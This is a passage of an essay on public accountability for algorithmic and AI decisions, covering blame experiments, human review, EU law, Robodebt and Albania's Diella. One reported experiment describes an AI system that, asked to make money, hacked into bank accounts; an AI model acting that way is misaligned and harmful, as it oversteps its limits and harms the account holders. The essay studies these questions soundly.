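Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on COMPAS shows how to avoid laundering, because it made clear that the judge remained responsible for the sentence. Courts and tribunals can also reject attempts at laundering. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. As Medsker and Virmani recount, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the customer C$812.

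### Whether relying on AI protects an official

A politician gains from blaming a machine only if the public accepts the excuse. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether it does with a story about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. The judge decided alone in some versions, and in others followed or rejected the advice of an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

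In two samples totaling 2,765 Americans, people blamed a judge who followed an algorithm's advice slightly more than one who decided alone, by 9 points on a 100-point scale. Rejecting the advice raised blame by 6 points. People also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the judge's share. In a later sample of 1,423 people, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. People who blamed a judge for following the algorithm often thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and one respondent explained that judges "hold the office".

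Judges may not realise this. Ozer and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to decide leniently in borderline cases. The researcher suggested that judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if their decision turned out to be wrong.

Feier and colleagues got a different result when they used real money. At a German university, 149 people solved puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was a person for about half of them and an algorithm with the same error rate for the rest. The other participant could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4.

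When the outcome was bad, people in the algorithm group who had relied on themselves got an average reward of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm got €1.30. Delegating to a person made hardly any difference (€0.73 against €0.83). Delegating to the algorithm therefore seemed to offer some protection, but the effect was small and only just statistically significant, and finding it in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differed. Even people who caused a bad outcome got a reward on average, so "punishment" mostly meant a smaller bonus.

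Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, ran a larger experiment with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity, and some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish them, with each point spent taking three from the decision-maker. Advice to act selfishly reduced the punishment for doing so, whether it came from a person or from GPT-4: participants spent an average of 5.41 points on selfish decision-makers who had received no advice, 4.35 on those advised by a person to be selfish, and 4.33 on those given the same advice by GPT-4. Participants considered decision-makers more responsible when the advice came from AI, but didn't punish them more.

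The results of these two experiments may differ because participants were punishing different things. In the German experiment the machine made a mistake, whereas in the American one a person chose to be selfish. People might forgive a minister for a model's error but still blame the minister for using a model to do something cruel.

Two studies of governments also reached different results. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by officials. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports a survey of 1,098 people in China, who blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the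 decision.

Discrimination may seem more deliberate than an administrative error, which could explain part of the difference. The Dutch also had a recent reason to distrust such excuses, because their government had resigned in 2021 after the tax authority, which used an algorithm to select cases for checks, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. But even the Dutch participants held a public body less responsible if an outside company had developed the algorithm. A minister who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to buy a model from a supplier. Buying one also makes it harder for the agency to control updates and keep records.

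Delegation can change how people behave, whoever gets the blame. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarises experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. More than 80% cheated when they could give the machine a general goal, and fewer did when they had to write explicit rules. A vague goal lets people get a dishonest result without asking for it. A minister could similarly tell a model to "reduce overpayments" without ordering anyone to refuse valid claims.

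### Whether people blame the machine itself

People blame machines even when they see little point in it. In 2021 Gabriel Lima and colleagues published two studies with 3,559 participants. Many wanted to punish AI systems and robots that had done harm, although they didn't think the machines had the mental states that normally make someone guilty. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved, and were unwilling to let them own assets that a court could take.

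How much people blame a machine seems to depend on how independent it looks. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system did so by hacking into bank accounts. On average, the 50 participants rated the system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, found that blame shifted towards the human instead. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake with loans, such as rejecting applicants unfairly, and nothing showed which member was at fault. Participants rated a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. This happened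 even when they imagined being that human themselves. The second study suggested that this was because people saw the AI as less autonomous. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, so the results need repeating.

The two findings are compatible because the system that hacked into the accounts had chosen a crime that nobody asked for, while the bank's system seemed to be doing a job within limits that other people had set. If this explanation is right, a government can influence who gets the blame by how it describes its system. Calling it an independent decision-maker would direct anger at the machine, while calling the same software a tool would direct anger at the people who use it.

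Blame that goes to a machine may also end up with the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript. They could divide the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI system, the person using it and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

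Three participants had started with the same division in the manuscript case but moved the system's 15% in different ways. The last column shows what the victim could recover of a $100,000 loss in a state that simply deducts the victim's own share:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system | Victim could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Participant who moved it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
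| Participant who spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Participant who shifted blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this shift was proportional rescaling, as in the table's third row. But the researchers could adjust for the rescaling in 95 verdicts, and in 26 of those the victim or the user still ended up with more than a proportional share.

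This experiment was small and didn't involve a government. But people harmed by a benefits agency could easily suffer in the same way, because a claimant could nearly always have done something better. If a model misreads a badly scanned medical report, a tribunal that can't blame the model may decide that the claimant should have sent a clearer copy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when an employee does harm at work, American law can add the employee's whole share of the fault to the employer's. A legislature could apply the same rule to a public body and its AI system, so that none of the model's share fell on the claimant.

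## Making a named person answerable for the machine

Under a rule that adds a model's share of the fault to that of the public body behind it, a claimant knows whom to sue, but parliament still has nobody to question. The usual solution is to have the AI system work out the decision and a named official sign it and answer for it. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in the United States, and finds the idea in both the White House's policy framework for AI and new state laws.

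When a named person signs for the machine's decisions, a minister can appoint her, question her and dismiss her. On paper, this arrangement keeps every feature people expect of an unelected official. But it is fair to hold the signer to account for a decision only if she could have stopped it.

### What the signer needs

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, by Schmitz and Bryson, holds that anyone responsible for an AI system's output needs "both discretionary space and aversion to punishment". Discretionary space is real freedom to decide otherwise. Aversion to punishment means that the person minds losing a job or going to prison, and can't choose to stop minding. Nobody can rely on an AI system to have this aversion, because whoever runs the system can add or delete it. An official who minds punishment but has no freedom to decide otherwise is a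 moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failures despite having little control over it.

Schmitz and Bryson also want officials to be able to check that a system works correctly. In practice, then, the official who signs needs four things:

- She knows enough about the law, the case and the system's weaknesses to recognise a wrong decision.
- She has time to look for one.
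- She can overrule the system without asking permission or harming her career.
- She loses something if she signs a wrong decision that she should have stopped.

Schmitz and Bryson think the knowledge an official needs is easier to get than people fear. She doesn't have to understand how a model works if she can compare its output with its input. If a model lists the points on which two documents disagree, for example, she can read both documents. She can check many office tasks this way, although she then repeats much of the work the model was supposed to save. This works less well for a claim that depends on what someone can "reasonably" do, because she can only compare the model's answer with her own opinion.

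A reviewer who can be penalized for the model's mistakes may still not check its decisions. Suppose that reading a file properly takes her one unit of effort, that 2% of the model's decisions are wrong, and that one wrong decision in ten is traced back to her. Reading a file then has a 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002, chance of saving her from a penalty. If she thinks only of herself, she will read it only if avoiding the penalty is worth more than 500 units of effort to her. If the supplier improves the model so that only 0.2% of its decisions are wrong, that threshold rises to 5,000 units, so a more accurate model gives her less reason to read.

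### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency might try to get around the word "solely" by adding a person at the end of the process and changing nothing else. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by advising that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied a similar test to Uber, which had blocked several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

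The Court of Justice's Schufa ruling, also from 2023, closed another loophole in the article by treating a credit score as itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The woman who brought the case had asked Schufa how it calculated her score, and the company had told her only the score and the general method. Without the ruling, Schufa would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it hadn't calculated it. The court didn't say how strongly a bank, or an official, must rely on a score for the ruling to apply.

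Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and systems that help judges apply the law, but not systems that set interest rates.

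The Act covers the reviewer's knowledge and power to overrule fairly well. But it sets no minimum time for reviewing each case, and it leaves penalties for the reviewer to employment law. Its high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

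### Thirty seconds for each decision

Time is where oversight most obviously breaks down. Suppose an official has to sign 900 of a model's decisions in a working day of seven and a half hours. That is 27,000 seconds, so each decision gets 30 seconds. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, she will see 18 wrong ones that day. Suppose she catches 30% of them:

18 × 0.30 = 5.4 stopped

18 − 5.4 = 12.6 sent out

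The human official signs about 13 wrong decisions a day, or nearly 2,800 over a year of 220 working days. She is formally responsible for all of them.

She will also overrule some of the 882 correct decisions. If she overrules only 1% of them, she adds about nine errors, more than she removed. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if she overrules fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions, and few people are that accurate in 30 seconds.

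The figures are invented, but the workload is plausible. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, says overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, 2025).

The agency could instead have the same official spend 15 minutes on each file, which would let her read 30 files a day. Suppose that she then catches 90% of the errors in them. The agency could pick those files at random, or a second system could pick the 30 most doubtful ones. The last row of the table assumes that the doubtful files contain half of the day's errors.

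| How she spends the day | Files she reads | Errors stopped | Errors sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on every file | 900 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| 15 minutes on random files | 30 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 15 minutes on doubtful files | 30 | 8.1 | 9.9 |

Reading the doubtful files stops the most errors, if the second system is good at finding them. Reading random files stops hardly any, but after a month an official will have read about 600 and can tell a parliamentary committee that roughly 2% of the model's decisions are wrong, give or take a percentage point. An official who spends 30 seconds on every file can't give that estimate. It would be more honest for her to sign for the system and its error rate than to sign 900 decisions she hasn't really read.

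### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Experiments have found catch rates even lower than 30%. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

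Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Some saw language model advice that contained deliberate mistakes in three of six cases. They scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted mistakes.

Those doctors were answering questions that had correct answers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied fairness instead, in an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. They followed a system that discriminated as readily as one designed to be fair, which suggests that having a person sign off on decisions may not protect people against discrimination.

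In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, one of which involved 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. An official who signs whatever a model recommends might equally have signed whatever a colleague recommended, although a colleague would not produce 900 recommendations a day, as a model can.

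Rare errors are also harder to spot. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images of objects for a target such as a tool, they missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has signed 400 good decisions in a row is also looking for something rare, and so is more likely to miss a bad decision.

Organisations can make this worse by requiring extra work from people who disagree with the system. In an experiment with 2,784 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) found that participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. Many agencies similarly let officials follow the system with a click but require a written justification to overrule it. From 2014 Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get.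 Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They may have left some results alone because the software was right, but they also had little time and worried about what their supervisors would say.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and later experiments largely support this. He also argues that the policies do harm, because promising a human overseer makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The overseers then become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

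A defender of oversight could reply that stopping five errors a day is better than stopping none, and it surely is for those five people. But that compares the system with a reviewer to the same system without one. If parliament would have rejected a system with a 2% error rate and accepted it only because an official signs everything, then the signature has let through 13 errors a day that would not otherwise have happened. (Human caseworkers might have made more, of course, which is why the agency ought to measure that too.)

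Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public, or a body that answers to it, would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. A benefits agency could collect the evidence fairly easily. It could plant 100 wrong decisions among the real ones over a few weeks, count how many its reviewers stopped, and publish the number.

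A reviewer at the end of the process can do little about a system that is working as intended. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to a system's visible outputs when the important choices were about its aims and data. Santoro would write limits on those choices into the system and the supplier's contract before deployment. That still leaves the question of whether the senior people who make those choices answer for them. Australia has tested this question more thoroughly than any other country.

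### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt, which was not AI in the modern sense, compared two databases and then did a division that anyone could have checked with a pocket calculator. That makes it an easy test of human accountability, because nobody in charge could claim that the machine was too complicated to understand.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers said they had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one, unless the person proved otherwise.

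Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income, and gets a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), that income would entitle her to only A$50 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the system calculates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and may add a 10% penalty.

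The scheme's designers had deliberately removed the officials who used to catch this. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses, described the change in its 2023 report (overview in Tasmanian Times, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023). Staff had previously examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted employers if necessary. The new plan was for about 867,000 reviews covering three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. People had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The letters left out the responsible team's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

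In early trials, only about 40% of people made contact. Anyone who didn't got a debt based on averaging. By late January 2017 this had happened to 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices didn't explain how the debts were calculated.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people told the court that they had considered suicide, and one mother said that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money he didn't owe.

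### Five years of warnings

Two departments were involved. Human Services ran the payments and designed the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. Lawyers and officials warned them repeatedly:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
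| December 2016 and January 2017 | News reports and a national welfare body described false debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging proved nothing | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services never had the draft finished |
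| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for a debt that a woman was contesting in court | Human Services recalculated her debt as nil and asked for more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave much the same advice | The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November |

Less senior staff had also noticed the problems. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the cases, wrote to the head of Human Services in 2017 to explain what was going wrong. She had the knowledge a reviewer needs but no power to stop the scheme.

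The outside watchdog, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, did no better. When it investigated in 2017, Social Services gave it new legal advice that supported averaging. When pressed for earlier advice, the department also handed over the 2014 advice, but claimed that the designers had since changed the scheme to let people correct the figures. The Royal Commission found this explanation untrue, since corrections had always been part of the plan. The Ombudsman didn't question in its report whether averaging was legal, and for the next two years ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

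The tribunal rulings should have been the most reliable warning, since each came from someone who had examined a particular debt. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the department could lose a case, repay one person, and ignore the ruling when it dealt with the next claimant.

### What happened to the people in charge

The victims eventually got their money back, and a first settlement added A$112 million. After the Royal Commission revealed what officials had known, lawyers reopened the case. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million that the government had agreed to pay, an average of A$3,800 each for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed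 to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Taxpayers provided that money. The officials' own losses depended a good deal on whether they still worked for the government. The Australian Public Service Commission says 16 people went before the inquiry it set up into breaches of the public service's code of conduct. In 2024 the inquiry found 97 breaches by 12 of them. ACOSS, the national welfare body that had warned about false debts, points out that two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, committed 25 of the breaches. The commissioner could not punish them because they had left the public service, and they would have to disclose the findings only if they applied for government work again. Four people still in the service were sanctioned, with penalties that SBS News lists as fines, demotions and reprimands.

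The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption body at first refused to investigate. An inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a retired High Court judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation began in April 2025, almost two years after the referral.

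In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as social services minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors because the important admissions witnesses made in its hearings can't be used in a criminal trial, and there wasn't enough other evidence to prove an offence.

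Morrison's case shows how hard it is to hold the person at the top responsible. In February 2015 he signed a document saying the scheme would need new legislation. The Royal Commission found that he did nothing to make sure his officials followed this up. But the anti-corruption commission blamed departmental shortcomings for his failure to notice that later advice was misleading, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. By then he had been prime minister for nearly four years, lost an election and left parliament. In 2021 Bill Shorten, then an opposition politician who had campaigned against Robodebt, complained that Morrison had not sacked, demoted or sanctioned any minister over it.

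Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, from whose bank account the government had taken A$11,500 without warning, called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing". *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) describes a staff member's claim that the agency, which replaced Human Services, mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission. If true, this would mean she had more to lose by giving evidence than some of the people the evidence was about.

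### The Dutch cabinet's resignation

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the tax authority's false accusations of childcare benefit fraud against more than 20,000 parents. The authority had often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them over small mistakes in their paperwork. Its risk model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring files by hand, but according to Amnesty International nobody told them why a file had scored highly, so they had little chance of noticing the discrimination. The resignation came two months before an election that was due anyway. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won it and led the next government. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge the tax authority.

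### What the names were worth

It mattered that people were in charge of Robodebt. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and could ask them who had taken income averaging out of the cabinet proposal, and why. It could also compare their answers with their emails, and it found that some of the answers were untrue. The victims' lawyers used the commission's findings to win the second settlement. If an AI officeholder had designed the scheme, investigators could have rerun the AI with different instructions, but there would have been no person to find guilty of misleading cabinet.

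On the other hand, having named officials in charge did little to stop the scheme while it was running. The senior officials could understand it and had the power to end it. They also had something to lose, but the danger they saw was disappointing ministers who wanted savings, and the penalties for breaking the law were remote. Most of those penalties came more than four years after the scheme ended, and they fell on people who hadn't yet retired or moved on. Anyone who objects to an AI decision-maker because a human would have been punished for the same mistake has to explain why so few people were punished for this one.

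Modern AI would make such cases harder to prove. The Federal Court thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Such knowledge will be much harder to prove with a language model than with a division by 26, because nobody can predict the model's errors and an official could truthfully say she didn't know.

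The named person's duties should therefore be ones an outsider can check without knowing what she was thinking. Before a system starts, she could sign a published statement of which law permits it, who gave the legal advice and what error rate the tests found. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme similarly recommended that new budget proposals state whether the government's own solicitors agree with the legal advice. She could also face penalties after leaving the job, for instance if part of a department head's pay is held back for five years.

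The named official could also have a duty to respond to tribunal rulings. Suppose the law required her to suspend a practice or appeal in open court within 14 days after a tribunal had overturned 20 of a system's decisions for the same reason. Human Services could then not have kept losing cases quietly. If the head of the department had missed the deadline, that would itself have been the offence, so nobody would have needed years of hearings to establish what she knew.

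## Applying the tests to Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, is already the named official who answers for an AI system with a minister's title. In September 2025 he presented Diella, a computer-generated woman in traditional Albanian dress, as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement, the state's buying from private companies. Probably no other country has come as close to having an AI officeholder. Much of the work in testing Diella is distinguishing between Rama's announcement, the legal documents and the software itself, which are quite different.

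### What the decrees did

Diella (Albanian for "sun") began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where people apply for official documents. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

Rama announced a much bigger job for Diella, which was to manage and award all public tenders (competitions for government contracts), according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*. The government gave no details of human oversight and did not address the risk that someone could manipulate the bot.

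Diella's role is more modest in the legal documents. President Bajram Begaj signed a decree on 12 September 2025 appointing Rama as prime minister, and another on 15 September appointing the cabinet. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes the wording on Diella, under which Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry of that name. This wording places a duty on Rama without giving Diella any power.

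Parliament met on 18 September to consider the new government's programme. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* explains that Rama gave Diella part of his speaking time because the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament* describes the video that followed, in which the avatar promised to help people rather than replace them. In the scripted speech, it also complained that people had hurt it by calling it unconstitutional.

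Parliament, the only elected body that could have examined the idea, hardly debated it. Opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote, and Fortune (2025) reports that the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

### What Diella has done since

There seems to be no public record of Diella awarding a tender. The German broadcaster DW describes it as still a chatbot and quotes the IT expert Besmir Semanaj as saying there is no public evidence that it has become an autonomous decision-maker. Rama has also scaled back his own description. By August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, he was saying that Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and helping to evaluate tenders is an adviser's job.

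Diella has been more prominent as a symbol. In October 2025 Rama told a conference in Berlin that it was pregnant with 83 children, by which he meant an AI assistant for each Socialist member of parliament. In February 2026 it won an award for government innovation in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. Rama defended it at the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026. According to the summary in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he called it an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, created to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. Albania's Constitutional Court used the same word in the full reasoning it published that November.

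### Rama's case and the question of control

Rama supports an AI minister because, he says, nobody can bribe it, threaten it or ask it to favour a relative. He has called Albania a country of cousins, and Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes his promise of tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

Albania's human ministers have not set a high standard for Diella. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) records that in October 2025 prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of manipulating tenders connected with a €190 million road tunnel. She denies wrongdoing. Whatever a court decides about her, a program with no bank account or family is clearly free of some of the usual temptations.

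The opposition's reply was that the government would use Diella to hide corruption. Fortune noted that it did not explain how. It isn't hard to think of a way, because somebody has to write the rules that an evaluator applies. Suppose two companies bid to build a road. Company A asks for €8 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, while company B asks for €10 million and scores 90. For price, the cheaper bid gets 100 points and B gets 80, since €8 million is 80% of €10 million. If price counts for 60% of the total and quality for 40%, A wins:

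A: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88

B: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 = 84

If an official who prefers B swaps the two weights before the tender opens, A gets 82 and B gets 86. B wins and the state pays €2 million more. Diella could calculate the scores perfectly with either set of weights. There are often good reasons to care more about quality than price, so the change wouldn't look suspicious. An official could also write a requirement that only B can meet, or alter the instructions that define quality for the model.

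Jakes raises a similar worry in the *New York Times*, that somebody could program such a minister to ignore corruption. Rama's argument therefore holds, but only for the person who evaluates the bids. Anyone who wants to rig a tender can still bribe whoever writes the criteria or maintains the software.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Sali Berisha, leader of the opposition Democratic Party, announced a constitutional challenge soon after the decrees, and 39 of the party's MPs brought it. The obvious objection is that a minister must be human, because Albania's constitution allows only people who could be elected to parliament, meaning adult citizens, to become ministers.

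An earlier case gave the objection some support, because the Court described an appointment process that a chatbot could not have passed. In 2019 President Ilir Meta refused to appoint Rama's choice of foreign minister, and the Court later took Meta's side. Exit News' *Constitutional Court Upholds President's Refusal to Appoint Foreign Minister* reports the Court's view that the prime minister, parliament and the president share responsibility for appointing ministers, and that the process should ensure that a minister has the qualities the constitution requires.

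The members of parliament also argued, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), that the decrees created a new ministry and gave out powers with no basis in law. On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected their request by a majority, so the decrees stand. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces its announcement, which considers three ways in which the Court might have taken the case:

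- It can review general rules made by the state. But the wording on Diella affects only Rama, and creates no new powers or bodies.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state institutions. But the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and it did not directly affect them.
- It can check whether somebody is eligible for a constitutional office. But whatever the decrees call Diella, it doesn't hold one.

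The full reasoning followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the Court described Diella as a program that is not a natural person, has no legal capacity and can't act independently. The rules on who may be a minister therefore don't apply to it. The Court also reasoned that the virtual ministry isn't a ministry, since it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

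The opposition had insisted that Diella could not be a minister. The Court largely agreed, and rejected the case partly for that reason. It found that the government had not given a minister's powers to a machine, so it did not have to decide whether a government may do so. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* adds that the Court considers creating the platform within the prime minister's powers.

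The Court did set a limit for the future, saying that using AI can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for them. If Diella started awarding contracts by itself, a company that lost a tender could cite this principle to challenge the award. But the company would first have to find out that Diella had made the decision. A government that wanted to avoid such a challenge could have an official sign whatever Diella recommended and keep no record of how closely anyone had read the recommendation.

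### The investigation of the agency and the actor's lawsuit

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors carried out an operation against an alleged criminal network at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Tirana Times (2025) reports that courts ordered restrictions on eight people and put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a group that systematically rigged the agency's tenders.

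IntelliNews describes the case as of August 2026, drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director, along with the owners of two technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. Prosecutors alleged that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money linked to the alleged scheme. These are accusations, and the investigation was still open. The contract to develop Diella was not among the tenders under suspicion.

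Rama has said that people should wait for the investigation's findings, and Jakes reports that the government says it has not interfered. According to Tirana Times, pro-Kremlin websites had spread a false story about Diella before the prosecutors acted, and one of them repeated it at least five times.

One allegation bears directly on Rama's argument. Prosecutors suspect that kidnappers seized a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If that is true, the kidnappers were threatening a bidder. An evaluator that nobody can frighten would not have protected him, and it might never have received any information about why his appeals stopped.

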